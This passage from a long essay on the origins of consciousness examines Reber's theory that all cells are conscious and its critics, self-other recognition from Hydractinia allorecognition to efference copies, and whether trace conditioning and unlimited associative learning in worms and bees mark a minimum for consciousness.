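Koch replied that excitability is necessary for consciousness but far from sufficient. In a major epileptic seizure, ions flood into the cells of the cortex, and the patient loses consciousness. Koch concluded that consciousness depends on which neurons are active and on the pattern of their activity. The seizure is good evidence about the consciousness of a person, but much weaker evidence about whether one cell could have some faint experience of its own. Koch shared the letter writers' hunch that it may feel like something to be a worm.

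Feinberg's more developed answer is that neurons make possible a kind of organisation that single cells lack. In a complex brain, higher and lower levels influence each other, as do cells within a level. Some levels form maps. The visual system, for example, preserves the layout of the retina as signals pass into the brain. Feinberg argues that experience emerges from such interactions, and divides its history into three stages. Single cells, which appeared about 3.5 billion years ago, sense but do not feel. Animals with simple nervous systems, from about 570 million years ago, are "presentient". Sentient animals followed between about 560 and 520 million years ago. They are the groups that the majority view counts as conscious, plus velvet worms.

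Feinberg offers an account of what neurons add, but does not establish why two-way traffic between levels should feel like anything. If the organisation is what counts, neurons matter because they are good at building it. Functionalists would point out that something else might in principle do the same.

Reber's own account has the same gap. Reber and colleagues say that a conscious cell needs a boundary membrane, a cell-wide apparatus for taking in and assessing information, and a memory. In *Biomolecular Basis of Cellular Consciousness via Subcellular Nanobrains*, Baluška, Miller and Reber (2021) propose that complex cells have two "nanobrains". One is the excitable outer membrane, and the other is the surface of the nucleus together with the centrosome, a structure that organises the cell's internal filaments. They suggest that vibrating filaments and the membrane produce fields that together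 generate a simple consciousness. Bacteria have no nucleus or centrosome, so the second nanobrain can't be what makes all life conscious. The proposal also doesn't explain why the membrane's field should feel like anything.

### The emergentist's dilemma

Reber's most interesting argument is about how consciousness began. Suppose that birds were the first conscious animals. Then at some point parents with no conscious experience had offspring with some, and we would need to explain what had changed. The same problem arises wherever we draw the line, and Reber compares the usual theories to a cartoon in which a scientist fills a hole in a proof with a miracle. If consciousness was there from the start of life, evolution only had to develop it further.

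Mallatt and Feinberg (2017), in *Consciousness is not inherent in but emergent from life*, reply that new features are common in living things and that consciousness could be one of them. Flight is an example. No bacterium flies, and no single step in evolution turned a non-flier into an eagle. Reber and colleagues mention flight and photosynthesis as dramatic gains, but insist that both had precursors in ancient bacteria and archaea. That may be so, but a precursor of experience need not be an experience, just as a precursor of flight need not fly.

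Still, the comparison with flight misses part of the worry. We can see how feathers, muscles and light bones add up to flying, because flying is something a body does, but we can't see in the same way how any arrangement of cells adds up to feeling. A halfway stage is also hard to picture. A faint experience is still an experience, so Feinberg's "presentient" animals either felt something or did not, unless the concept of experience is vague. Reber has found a difficulty for anyone who thinks that consciousness evolved late.

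Reber's theory moves the difficulty back to the first cell but does not remove it. Life arose from chemistry and, according to the theory, consciousness arose with it, so at some point things with no experience gave rise to things with some. Reber admitted in 2016 that the theory requires a miracle, though "a very small one", and in 2023 he and his colleagues wrote that they have their own emergentist's dilemma. They leave its solution to research on the origin of life.

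Explaining how consciousness arises in a cell may be no easier than explaining how it arises in a brain. A cell is simpler, which might make the search for a mechanism easier, but the gap between no experience and some experience is the same in both cases, and a cell has less machinery that could explain it. The philosopher Derek Ball makes this complaint in *No help on the hard problem* (2016), a commentary on Reber's claim to have dissolved the puzzle of why physical processes feel like anything.

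Reber would probably reply with a comparison to physics. Physicists accept as a basic fact that matter comes with gravity, and Reber holds that certain kinds of organic form come with subjective experience in the same way. But a basic law of this sort could just as well connect experience to certain kinds of brain. Reber's version is simpler because it doesn't draw a line among animals, though it still needs one between living and non-living things. Biologists working on the origin of life do not expect that line to be sharp. Reber thinks life probably arose as chemical functions accumulated until they reached a threshold, and Feinberg says much the same about consciousness.

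The claim that later organisms must have inherited consciousness from early cells also has a problem. Reber and colleagues rely on the maxim "if it works, it stays", but Mallatt, Blatt and colleagues answer that evolution often removes traits. Reber's own 2018 paper considered that plants might have lost sentience because it costs energy and a rooted organism has less use for it. If plants could lose sentience, a liver cell could too, and we could not infer that every living cell is conscious even if the first ones were.

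### Plants and anaesthetics

Reber and colleagues now say that plants are conscious. Their most striking evidence is that anaesthetics work on plants. They ask why a species that feels no pain would be sensitive to compounds that block pain, and why plants would make their own anaesthetics when wounded.

Robinson and colleagues explain that anaesthetics act in humans mainly on ion channels, certain receptors and microtubules, which are part of a cell's internal scaffolding. Plant cells have many of the same components, so the drugs disturb them too. An anaesthetic relieves a person's pain because the cells it disturbs belong to a system that produces pain. A local anaesthetic will also stop a nerve in a dish from firing, though nobody thinks that nerve was in pain.

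The drugs that plants make seem to be defences against being eaten. Opium poppies and their relatives hold morphine and codeine in special vessels, and when an animal bites through the vessels, the drugs sedate it and discourage it from eating more. Plants store other drugs, such as nicotine and cocaine, in sealed compartments within cells or in specialised cells. Robinson and colleagues point out that the compounds escape only when a cell ruptures and dies, and that barriers protect the living cells next to it. A plant therefore could not dose itself as the argument requires.

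Mallatt, Blatt and colleagues also compare the signals that follow injury in plants and in people. The plant signals travel at about a millimetre per second, compared with half a metre to two metres per second in the slow pain fibres of humans, and a plant needs ten minutes to several hours before it can send another. Slowness alone proves little, since a slow creature might feel slowly. It matters more that the signals have a known function, which is to switch on the plant's chemical defences.

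More recent work has repeated the anaesthetics argument without strengthening it. *A litmus test for plant consciousness* (2025) notes that ether stops a whole plant from responding while leaving its cells alive, and that anaesthetics can also affect individual cells. Both Reber's supporters and his critics can accept these findings. *Plant cognition after Darwin* (2026) compares the plant results to experiments that researchers have used to argue that fish are sentient. The comparison is a fair challenge to anyone who relies on drug sensitivity alone, but drug sensitivity alone would be poor evidence of sentience in fish too.

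### Conscious cells and unconscious brains

Much of what a human brain does is unconscious, such as adjusting our balance, running reflexes and registering images that flash by too quickly for us to notice. Living cells do all of this, and Robinson and colleagues cite the objection that such processing would be impossible if each nerve cell were conscious.

Unconscious reflexes don't refute the theory that every living cell is conscious. When we call a reflex unconscious, we mean that the person doesn't experience it. The cells in the spinal cord might each have some experience that the person has no access to, just as one person has no access to another's. But then the consciousness of the cells doesn't explain the consciousness of the person. The neurons involved in a reflex are as alive as those involved in a toothache, so something other than life must make the toothache part of someone's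 experience.

Injuries raise the same problem. Mallatt, Blatt and colleagues point out that a person can lose large numbers of body cells without becoming less conscious, whereas damage to the brain can diminish consciousness or end it. Reber's answer was that, when nervous systems evolved, the other cells "turned over" consciousness to them while keeping their own. He called this a speculative framework, and it is hard to think of a test for it. It also gives neurons a special role after all. If muscle and liver cells had to hand something over to neurons to produce a unified mind, Reber needs an account of what neurons add just as much as his opponents do. (Whether a single neuron in a human brain might have experiences of its own is a further proposal, with its own supporters.)

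### What could count as evidence

Brian Key, a neuroscientist who thinks fish feel no pain, argues in *Cellular basis of consciousness* that the theory has little explanatory or predictive power. Reber and colleagues partly agree, writing that consciousness is by definition private and "unsuited to outside measurement". If they mean this strictly, no experiment could favour their theory over its rivals.

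Less direct evidence could still matter. The theory would gain considerable support if researchers found that people lose consciousness exactly when some process inside individual neurons stops, and that every living cell has the same process. As a possible lead, Baluška and colleagues mention that the anaesthetic isoflurane stops the movement of tiny spines on neurons, and that this movement depends on actin, a protein that plant and animal cells share. But anaesthetics do many things at once, so this doesn't show that the effect on actin causes the loss of consciousness. Evidence against the theory would be a case in which the cells carry on working but consciousness disappears because the pattern of activity among them has changed. Koch's example of the seizure is close to that. Even then, a defender could say that only the person's consciousness had gone and that the cells still had theirs.

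Behaviour can also be used to test for consciousness. Mallatt, Blatt and colleagues propose two markers of consciousness, which are an advanced ability to learn from the rewards and punishments that follow one's own actions, and internal maps of the surroundings. They also say that single cells are capable only of simpler learning such as habituation, but the work on amoebae and *Paramecium* casts doubt on this. By their standard, that work does not help Reber much, because they hold that linking two events does not require consciousness either. If a single cell showed both markers, however, they would have to accept that it was conscious or give up the markers.

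None of the 2025 and 2026 papers discussed here reports such a cell. Some of the disagreement is now about definitions. *De-anthropomorphizing the mind* (2026) applies "sentience" to all life, but in simple organisms it means only regulation that is sensitive to what is good or bad for them. The paper reserves felt experience for particular kinds of organisation, typically nervous systems. This view is compatible with nearly everything Reber's critics say. *On the origin of Earth's Universal BioConsciousness* (2026) instead builds a larger theory on the claim that consciousness began with the first cells, around 3.8 billion years ago.

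Reber accepted in 2018 that the burden of proof lay with him, and added that his critics had to give a principled reason why experience cannot exist without a nervous system. They can reject his theory without one, because the evidence from cells has other explanations and the argument from origins applies to his theory as well. But Robinson and colleagues also accept the claim that experience requires a nervous system. Reber's demand is fair for that claim, and the best answer his critics can offer so far is that every creature we are confident is conscious has a brain.

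## How simple organisms tell self from other

If every cell were aware of itself, as Reber and colleagues maintain, we would expect even the simplest organisms to tell themselves apart from everything else. In some sense they do, and several theorists treat this as a sign of consciousness. Proponents of unlimited associative learning, for instance, count the self-other distinction among the hallmarks of consciousness. But "telling self from other" covers at least three abilities, which need very different mechanisms. An organism may recognise its own tissue by chemical labels, separate the sensations its own movements cause from those with an outside cause, or represent itself as a self, as people do when they recognise their own face in a mirror.

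### Recognising one's own tissue

*Hydractinia symbiolongicarpus*, a relative of corals and jellyfish, lives on snail shells that hermit crabs carry around. *The Hydractinia allorecognition system* (Nicotra, 2021) describes how a larva attaches to a passing shell and turns into a polyp, a small tube with a mouth and tentacles. Runners called stolons spread from its base and sprout more polyps, until a colony that began as one fertilised egg covers much of the shell. Parts of the same colony fuse when they meet, but different colonies usually fight. They grow special stolons that rise off the shell and fire microscopic stinging barbs into the neighbour's tissue, until one colony overgrows the other or an unoccupied strip separates them.

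Two genes, *Alr1* and *Alr2*, largely decide which of these happens. A colony has two copies of each gene, and the copies may be different versions. Powell, Moreno and colleagues (2011), in *Genetic Background and Allorecognition Phenotype in Hydractinia symbiolongicarpus*, state the rules that hold in laboratory lines. Suppose a colony has versions a and b of *Alr1*, and versions m and n of *Alr2*:

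| Neighbour's *Alr1* | Neighbour's *Alr2* | Shared versions | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, c | m, o | One of each gene | The colonies fuse |
| a, c | o, p | *Alr1* only | They fuse, then separate |
| c, d | o, p | None | They reject each other |

Each gene codes for a protein that sits on the surface of the colony's cells. When researchers made mammalian cells produce these proteins, most versions stuck only to copies of themselves on neighbouring cells. So two colonies probably fuse when both kinds of protein have a match on the other colony, though Nicotra notes that nobody had yet tested this in living colonies.

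Unrelated colonies rarely match because the genes vary so much. One population had at least 194 versions of *Alr2*. If all were equally common, two unrelated colonies would share one about 2 per cent of the time (four possible pairings, each with a 1 in 194 chance of matching), and permanent fusion also needs a match at *Alr1*. Powell and colleagues report that two of 535 wild animals surveyed fused, at least briefly, with laboratory lines, and both carried matching versions. These genes do not fully explain fusion, since a few colonies with matching versions still fail to fuse, and other genes nearby may be involved.

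Fusing with an unrelated colony is risky for a *Hydractinia* colony because the other colony's stem cells can migrate into it and turn into eggs or sperm, so that it ends up producing the other's offspring.

The cells of a *Hydractinia* colony detect a label that only roughly separates self from other, so their response doesn't show that the colony knows itself. The two genes lie close together, so an offspring normally inherits one matching set from each parent and can fuse with both of them. If the parents have no versions in common, it can also fuse with about three quarters of its full siblings, because the chance that two siblings received different sets from both parents is ½ × ½ = ¼. Rinkevich (2025), in *From seabed to sickbed*, describes a similar system in the sea squirt *Botryllus schlosseri*. Its colonies fuse if they share one version of a single gene region and reject each other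 if they don't, regardless of how similar the rest of their DNA is. *Hydractinia* rarely reacts to other species of its group and never to the other organisms on the shell.

According to *Invertebrate Immunity, Natural Transplantation Immunity, Somatic and Germ Cell Parasitism*, mammals, including humans, tell their own tissue from another individual's mainly by MHC proteins, which display fragments of other proteins to T cells. Natural killer cells can react when a cell lacks the body's own MHC proteins, an absence immunologists call "missing self". The *Hydractinia* genes and the MHC genes both occur in long runs of similar genes produced by repeated duplication. In *An Ancient, Structurally Conserved Allorecognition Gene Complex*, Rivera, Petty and Baxevanis (2026) suggest that the two groups may share an origin, but the comparison is still under way.

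The immune "self" is no easier to define than the *Hydractinia* one. Rinkevich reviews several rival theories of what immune cells respond to, including one in which they respond to signs of danger, not foreignness. Mothers can carry cells from a fetus in their blood for decades. Even bacteria need some way to tell self from other when they store snippets of viral DNA as a defence, because storing their own DNA would be harmful.

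None of this recognition needs neurons, and it can happen inside a conscious creature without the creature feeling it. A person's immune system may attack a transplanted kidney that the person wants to keep, and the person does not feel the T cells inspecting it. If proteins that bind to matching proteins explain what a cell does, then its ability to recognise tissue gives us no reason to think that the cell itself feels anything. In the same way, the chemical explanation of how bacteria swim removed a reason to think that bacteria feel anything.

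### Sensations an animal causes itself

When an animal moves, its own movements stimulate its senses, and it needs to avoid reacting as if something else had caused the stimulation. Stationary animals largely avoid this problem. Vallortigara (2021), in *The Efference Copy Signal as a Key Mechanism for Consciousness*, gives the example of a crawling worm. Crawling stimulates touch receptors all over the worm's skin, but the worm doesn't recoil as it would if something touched it.

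Biologists call sensory effects of the animal's own actions reafference, and effects of outside events exafference. One way to separate them is for the brain to send a copy of each movement command to the senses, where it serves as a prediction. This copy is an efference copy or corollary discharge. The calculation is a subtraction:

outside change = sensed change − predicted self-caused change

When a fly turns 30 degrees to the left, the turn alone should shift the image on its eyes 30 degrees to the right. If the image shifts 35 degrees instead, the other 5 degrees come from an outside change, perhaps a gust of wind that pushed the fly further round.

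Erich von Holst and Horst Mittelstaedt, who introduced the idea in 1950, found evidence for it by turning a fly's head upside down and fixing it there with wax. The fly then circled continuously in one direction or the other, though it moved almost normally in the dark. With the head inverted, a left turn of 30 degrees shifts the image 30 degrees to the left (−30) instead of to the right (+30). Subtracting the expected shift gives −30 − 30 = −60, the same signal the fly would get if something had spun it 60 degrees to the right. The fly corrects by turning further left, which increases the error.

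Jékely, Godfrey-Smith and Keijzer (2021), in *Reafference and the origin of the self in early nervous system evolution*, argue that animals sensed the effects of their own actions before they had neurons, and that the copy of the motor command evolved later. A sponge, which has no neurons, pumps water through its body to feed, and hair-like cilia near the outlet probably detect the current. If the current drops because the canals are clogged, the sponge contracts and expels the waste. *Trichoplax*, a millimetre-sized disc without neurons or muscles, has cells containing a tiny crystal that shifts when the animal tilts, and individuals without these cells cannot climb a slope.

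An animal can sense the effects of its own actions without registering them as its own. The crystal in *Trichoplax* shifts the same way whether the animal tilts itself or a wave tilts it. But the larva of the marine worm *Platynereis* distinguishes self-caused from external effects with almost no calculation. Some of its flow sensors sit at the tip of its head, where the current from its own swimming cancels out, so they detect mostly outside currents.

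The roundworm *C. elegans* seems to have a true motor copy. Its two RIA neurons receive signals from the neurons that move its head, and each tracks those movements in separate compartments of the cell. The whole animal has 302 neurons, and a handful of them do this job. Larger brains make better predictions. When a fish stops beating its tail, it keeps gliding, and water still flows past the sensors along its side. Its brain continues to damp their signals although no command is going to the muscles, so it must in effect predict how its body will move through water.

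It is less clear whether a single cell can tell self from other. Jékely and colleagues accept that reafference occurs in single cells but leave them out of their survey. *E. coli* uses its own motion to find food, but food concentration is the only input in the two equations for its navigation. If food drifted towards a cell that was not moving, its receptors would respond just as they do when the cell swims towards food. *Paramecium* speeds up when bumped from behind and changes direction when bumped in front. The response depends on where the bump lands, and the known mechanism, a flow of ions through membrane channels, does not require the cell to register whether it caused the bump itself. A cell could in principle keep a chemical copy of its own commands, and it would be worth looking for one.

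Vallortigara thinks the motor copy explains feeling as well as movement. On this theory, a sensation began as a bodily reaction at the place of contact, and the animal keeps a copy of that reaction. If you move your finger to touch an object, the command that moved your arm cancels the copy, and you perceive the object without much feeling in the finger. If the object hits your resting finger, nothing cancels the copy, and you feel something happening to you. An animal needs at least a sensory neuron, a motor neuron and one neuron in between to do this, so consciousness would require at least three correctly wired neurons.

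The theory fits the way touch works, since our own movements dull the sensations they cause. It explains when a signal counts as happening to me, but Vallortigara doesn't show why such a signal should feel like anything. Engineers can easily build the same kind of comparison between two signals into a machine. A robot vacuum cleaner may calculate from its wheels that it has gone 50 centimetres, measure that it has gone only 45, and infer that it slipped on a rug. Few people would take this as evidence that the slip felt like something to the robot.

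### Representing oneself

Passing the mirror test takes far more than telling one's own movements apart from outside events, because the animal has to connect its reflection with its own body. Researchers mark an animal where it can see the mark only in a mirror, then watch whether it uses the reflection to find the mark on itself, as chimpanzees often do.

Passing may be fairly good evidence of consciousness, but failing is weak evidence against it. No one has suggested that *Stentor* would pass, so the argument about single cells has to rest on something much simpler.

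### From a boundary to a point of view

Some philosophers think that an organism doesn't need any special ability to count as a self, because being alive is already enough. An argument from there to consciousness goes like this:

1. A living thing makes and maintains the boundary between itself and its surroundings, which makes it a self.
2. A self has a point of view, because things can be good or bad for it.
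3. To have a point of view is to have experience.

The premise about boundaries draws on the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela, who in the 1970s described living things as autopoietic, or self-producing. A cell's chemical reactions make its membrane, and the membrane holds the chemicals together so the reactions can continue. In this way a cell, unlike a stone, maintains its own boundary.

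The philosopher Evan Thompson, who worked with Varela, developed the idea that an organism that tells self from other has a point of view. In *Living Ways of Sense Making*, Thompson (2011) holds that living beings bring significance into the world by interacting with it. Sugar, for example, is food only because some organisms live on it. In *Précis of Mind in Life*, he concludes, "Where there is life there is mind". This sounds like Reber's theory, but Thompson's "mind" need not include feeling.

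Thompson (2022), in *Could All Life Be Sentient?*, finds a plausible case that this picture of life implies that all organisms feel, but stops short of the last premise because a gap remains between responding differently to what is good or bad for oneself and feeling good or bad. That seems right to me. The argument uses "point of view" in two senses. In the first, a bacterium has a point of view because sugar helps it and some other chemicals harm it, which follows from its being alive. In the second, having a point of view means that there is something it is like to be the bacterium, and the premises about boundaries don't establish that.

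Thompson also thinks the case for the rival view, that only animals are sentient, is inconclusive. That is fair, but it supports leaving the question open and doesn't fix the flaw in the argument.

### The hungry amoeba

Glasgow (2018), in *Minimal Selfhood and the Origins of Consciousness*, defines a minimal self as something that maintains itself, reproduces itself, and contains itself within a boundary of its own making, with parts that depend on one another. A whirlpool maintains itself for a while but doesn't meet the other conditions, so it is only "self-like". By this definition, every free-living cell is a minimal self.

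Being a minimal self is not enough for consciousness, which Glasgow thinks evolved to steer a moving organism towards what is good for it. Three further conditions follow from this:

- **The organism must steer.** Plants don't qualify, and neither does *E. coli*, which is so small that collisions with water molecules constantly knock it off course, and which finds food by a lopsided random walk.
- **The movement must come from the organism.** Some bacteria contain magnetic crystals that line them up with the Earth's field, but dead cells line up too.
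- **The behaviour must depend on the organism's own needs.** An alga that always swims towards light has no varying appetite. Nor, apparently, does *Vorticella*, a single cell that seems never to have had enough to eat.

The amoeba meets all of these. *Amoeba proteus* hunts more actively when prey is scarce. When prey is abundant, it hardly moves and puts out pockets to catch whatever comes by. After a large meal, it rests. Glasgow therefore concludes that amoebae and some other predatory single cells have hunger, and with it an elementary consciousness.

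Glasgow's theory is more careful than Reber's, and it gives us something to look for. But its conclusion follows partly from Glasgow's definition of consciousness "in this primitive sense" as the ability to align one's movement with one's interests. By that definition the amoeba is conscious, but we still don't know whether it feels hungry, because an internal gauge of how much food the cell has stored would produce the same behaviour.

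Glasgow reports that in the 1940s doctors gave some surgical patients curare, believing it was an anaesthetic. It only paralysed them, so they lay still and afterwards complained of excruciating pain. This doesn't refute a theory about how consciousness began, but it shows that human experience is not the same thing as guided movement. We can ask people what they felt, but Glasgow accepts that with an amoeba we have only its movement to go on.

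### Immune cells and robots

Anyone who thinks that drawing a boundary between self and other is enough for consciousness has to accept that T cells are conscious, and perhaps robot vacuum cleaners too, since they also draw such a boundary in a sense. Defenders of this view can add a further requirement, and there are two obvious candidates.

One possible condition for consciousness is metabolism, or more generally being alive. *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* defends the view that only living systems are conscious, though not necessarily all of them. This would rule out the vacuum cleaner, which doesn't build or repair itself. Keijzer likewise warns against assuming that simple robots are deeply similar to nervous systems. But the condition doesn't rule out T cells, liver cells or plants, all of which metabolise. The qualification "not necessarily all" implies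 that something else is needed.

The other candidate is action by the whole organism. Jékely and colleagues' concept of the "body-self" would fit here. It is an organisation that ties sensing and acting together so that an animal works as one unit. They offer it as an account of how bodies evolved, without claiming that it brings experience. Glasgow does connect whole-organism action to consciousness, and uses it to exclude most of the cells in an animal's body. These cells are held in place by their neighbours and stay alive only while the neighbours send survival signals. If the signals stop, the cell kills itself. On Glasgow's account, such a cell is not maintaining itself in the required sense, and a cell that never moves around has no use for awareness of its surroundings, so the self is the whole animal.

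Macrophages, the immune cells that crawl through the body and swallow bacteria, are a harder case because they behave much like amoebae. Glasgow first answers that they serve the animal's interests and have none of their own, but then asks whether a macrophage can be full, and thinks it at least plausible that its appetite varies. In that case, Glasgow writes, either consciousness does not depend on selfhood, or macrophages retain some selfhood within the body. Glasgow leans towards selfhood being a matter of degree. I find this honest, but it weakens the theory. If a macrophage may be slightly conscious, then requiring whole-organism action no longer excludes body cells. If it is not conscious, although it hunts as an amoeba does, then consciousness depends on whom the hunting benefits, and it is hard to see why that should affect how the hunting feels.

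Social amoebae raise the same difficulty. They live and hunt as single cells, but when food runs out, thousands crawl together into a slug that moves as one body. On Glasgow's account, each cell would presumably lose its consciousness, or most of it, when it joined the slug.

Glasgow considers a self-steering car that also refuels itself, and so has something like an appetite, but excludes it because its steering system is a separate unit. Without that unit, the car would lose only the ability to steer itself, whereas an amoeba's internal scaffolding serves as skeleton, muscle and signalling system at once. This difference is real, but it concerns how tightly a system's parts depend on one another, which is closer to what integrated information theory measures than to telling self from other. An engineer could presumably build a more integrated car. A defender could then fall back on the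 requirement that the system be alive, so the theory would need both conditions together.

Requiring both metabolism and whole-organism action is consistent, and it admits amoebae while excluding robot vacuum cleaners and most liver cells. But metabolism seems to be included mainly to exclude robots, and whole-organism action to exclude body cells. Neither explains why a system that meets both requirements should have experience. Jonathan Edwards, who thinks that individual neurons in our brains are conscious, rejects this whole approach. In *The Case for Conscious Experience Being in Individual Neurons* (Edwards and Somov, 2023), the psychologist Pavel Somov offers the amoeba as an example of a subject, because it maintains itself and makes a "me/not-me" distinction. Edwards doubts that self-production has anything to do with being a subject.

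Glasgow's criterion also ranks creatures differently than a neuron count would. The upside-down jellyfish *Cassiopea* has thousands of neurons and even a sleep-like state at night, but its pulsing does not take it anywhere in particular, so Glasgow doubts that it is ever truly awake. By this criterion, the jellyfish would not be conscious, but an amoeba, which has no neurons, would be.

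## Worms and bees: is there a minimum number of neurons?

Anyone who accepts the threshold claim should be able to say roughly where the minimum lies. The majority view includes insects but not worms like the roundworm *C. elegans*, so on that view the minimum falls between the roundworm's 302 neurons and the honeybee's little under a million. If the number itself matters, something should change between those two numbers that explains why one animal feels and the other doesn't.

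Biologists know the worm's nervous system better than any other. In 1986 John White, Sydney Brenner and colleagues published a nearly complete map of it, with about 7,000 connections, traced through electron microscope images of thin slices. A later paper, *Principles for coding associative memories in a compact neural network*, describes how researchers trained worms to link a smell, butanone, with something good or bad, then identified the individual neurons that carry short-term and long-term memories of each kind. None of this shows whether the worm feels anything. A wiring diagram shows which neurons can signal to which, but we would still need a theory of which arrangements matter.

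### Learning across a gap

In ordinary conditioning, the signal and the outcome overlap. In trace conditioning, the signal stops a few seconds before the outcome arrives, so the animal has to keep some record, or trace, of the signal in the meantime.

Trace conditioning interests consciousness researchers because it seems to require awareness in people. The bee researchers Macri, Baciadonna and Giurfa cite evidence that people learn across a gap only if they become aware that the signal predicts the outcome, and that distracting them during the gap prevents learning. When the signal and outcome overlap, people can learn the connection without noticing it.

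In *Mind the Gap*, Szyszka, Demmler and colleagues (2011) trained honeybees to link a smell with sugar. They fixed each bee in a plastic tube, blew the smell over it and touched its antennae and tongue with sugar water. A hungry bee sticks out its tongue for sugar, and a bee that has learned the link does so in response to the smell alone. The bees had six rounds, ten minutes apart.

| Training | Smell lasts | Sugar starts | Bees responding by the end of training | Half an hour later |
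|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 6 seconds | 5 seconds after the smell starts | about 72% | 70% |
| Gap | 0.5 seconds | 5 seconds after the smell starts | about 33% | 39% |

So bees can learn across a gap, though fewer of them manage it. The longest interval that worked was 6 seconds from the start of the smell to the start of the sugar. When the sugar came 6 seconds before the smell, no bee responded to the smell afterwards. This control matters because sugar could simply have made the bees more responsive to everything, an explanation researchers have struggled to rule out in single cells.

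Leftover smell doesn't explain the result either. Szyszka and colleagues sucked the scented air away, and the first burst of activity in the bees' smell neurons ended within about a second of the puff. Those neurons stayed somewhat active afterwards, but that activity did not predict how the bees perceived the smell, so the bees must keep their record of it somewhere else.

Macri and colleagues then repeated the comparison with distractions. Stroking the bees with a feather or flashing a light during the gap stopped them from learning, but the same distractions did not impair ordinary learning. The researchers suggest that the bees use a form of conscious attention. The result resembles findings in people, but any record that a small circuit has to keep active for several seconds would be easy to disturb, whether or not the bee was aware of it. A simulated network modelled on part of the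 bee's brain also learns across the gap, and its results match those of real bees when a distractor is present.

Lee and Horvitz (2021), in *C. elegans Can Learn To Associate a Temporally Precise Delivery*, paired a smell that meant nothing to worms with short-wavelength light, which makes them back away. After training, the worms backed away from the smell, but only if the smell and the light had come in the right order and close together. They learned even when there was a short gap between the two. The memory faded within minutes.

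This result calls for caution because it comes from a short conference abstract and the smell may have lingered. Birch, Ginsburg and Jablonka (2020), in *Unlimited Associative Learning and the origins of consciousness*, warn that even in insects it is hard to be sure a smell has gone when the outcome arrives. *Fear conditioning in invertebrates* describes a different experiment, in which worms learned to avoid a normally attractive smell that researchers had paired with acid, but learned less the longer the gap between the smell and the acid.

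If the worm result holds, learning across a gap does not separate the worm from the bee. Rivi, Ponkshe and colleagues (2026), in *Trace conditioning*, conclude from worms, insects and snails that bridging a gap does not require complex neural architecture. Anyone who treats this ability as proof of awareness would then have to accept that the worm's 302 neurons are enough for awareness. It seems more likely that different animals learn across a gap in different ways. Mammals depend on the hippocampus for it, and worms have no comparable structure. The chemistry may differ too. Rivi and colleagues cite work in which honeybees needed the signalling chemical serotonin to learn across a gap, whereas Lee and Horvitz found that worms with defective serotonin signalling learned to link the smell and the light faster than normal worms.

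### What the bee can do and the worm apparently can't

*Humans, fish, spiders and bees inherited working memory and attention* describes a test in which worms found food in one arm of a T-shaped maze. Once the food was gone, 71 per cent of them turned to the same side again, and three quarters of these also crawled along the same surface as before, either the floor or the wall. The article treats this as probable evidence of working memory, but a worm could do the same by repeating a movement, without remembering where the food was.

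What bees learn is different in kind from what worms learn. Bees can learn that a new combination of visual features predicts sugar, and they can learn what one smell means from another they already know. They also learn rules and sort objects into categories. They do all this with a brain smaller than a cubic millimetre (*Cognitive neuroscience and miniature brains*, 2025). In Davidson et al. (2025), *Duration discrimination in the bumblebee Bombus terrestris*, free-flying bumblebees used the duration of a flashing light, between half a second and five seconds, to choose where to feed. Honeybees can also use an unrewarded signal to predict a later rewarded one (*Honey Bees Can Use Sequence Learning to Predict Rewards*).

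Nobody has shown learning of this kind in *C. elegans*, partly because the worm has no image-forming eyes and so can't see patterns. An animal can fail a test because of poor senses, so failure alone doesn't show that it has too few neurons.

### Unlimited associative learning

The most developed proposal for where consciousness begins is based on this difference in learning. Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka worked it out over two decades. *In Search of the Origins of Consciousness* (2019), Birch's review of their book, raised problems for the theory. He then joined them in writing the 2020 paper, where they responded with explicit predictions.

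Their method copies one from research on the origin of life. Biologists disagree about what life is, but most accept a list of features that are together enough for it, such as metabolism and a boundary. Some of them then looked for a single property that nothing could have unless life with all those features existed, and settled on unlimited heredity, the ability to pass on open-ended variation. For consciousness, Birch and colleagues propose unlimited associative learning, which allows an animal to form far more associations than it could ever use in its lifetime. It has five features:

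- **Compound signals.** The animal can learn about a combination, such as a black-and-yellow buzzing thing with a particular smell.
- **New signals.** The signal can be something that previously meant nothing to the animal.
- **Second-order conditioning.** A learned signal can give meaning to another signal, which allows long chains.
- **Trace conditioning.** The animal can learn across a gap.
- **Rewritable values.** If something good turns bad, the animal quickly changes its response.

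They argue that an animal with all of these must also have eight hallmarks of consciousness, which most researchers would accept as enough when they occur together.

| Hallmark | Why open-ended learning is supposed to need it |
|---|---|
| Information is available to many systems at once | To combine several senses |
| Features are bound into objects (a blue box, instead of blueness and boxness) | To learn about a compound signal |
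| Selective attention | To pick the signal out from its background |
| Representation of the world and the body | To store what the signal was |
| Integration over time | To learn chains of events |
| A system for evaluating things | To register an outcome as good or bad |
| Agency and a body | To choose actions and learn from them |
| A distinction between self and other | To separate the effects of its own actions from outside events |

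The list does not include a number of neurons. Ginsburg and Jablonka apply the test to behaviour and conclude that most vertebrates pass it, along with octopuses, squid, cuttlefish and some arthropods, including honeybees and fruit flies. They think roundworms, earthworms and sea slugs probably fail. Even for honeybees the conclusion is an inference, because researchers had found several of the abilities in separate experiments, some with smells and some with sights, but nobody had tested the whole set together.

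Birch and colleagues also say how the theory could fail. People shown a picture so briefly that they report not seeing it should be unable to learn about it in any of the five ways, though they may still learn in simpler ways. The same should hold for people with blindsight, who can respond to things in a part of the visual field where they report seeing nothing. The theory is more useful than Reber's because these tests could show it is wrong. But the evidence has to come from people, and the worm's apparent success with gaps already suggests that an ability which requires awareness in us may not require it elsewhere.

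The weakest step in the argument is the one from open-ended learning to the hallmarks of consciousness. Birch and colleagues accept that engineers might build an AI system with open-ended learning and few of the hallmarks. They reply that such a machine would exist only because conscious animals had designed it, just as a computer virus exists only because living things do. This defends the historical claim that no open-ended learning existed before conscious animals did, but it does less to show that bees are conscious. If open-ended learning is possible without the hallmarks, it might also have evolved without them, and we would need a reason to think it didn't.

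The hallmarks are also disputed. Defenders of higher-order theories, who hold that a mental state is conscious only if the creature represents itself as having it, deny that the eight hallmarks are enough. Biopsychists such as Reber can accept that they are enough but think consciousness requires far less. Birch and colleagues are not troubled by this second objection, because they offer their test only as positive evidence. On their account, an animal that passes is conscious, but one that fails may be conscious too, so the theory does not provide a minimum.

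### Two proposals about wiring

Todd Feinberg and Jon Mallatt base their criteria for consciousness on features of the brain. These include the levels of processing and internal maps that Feinberg emphasises, along with many types of neuron and mechanisms for attention and memory. One of their lists also includes a brain of more than 100,000 neurons, with a question mark after the figure.

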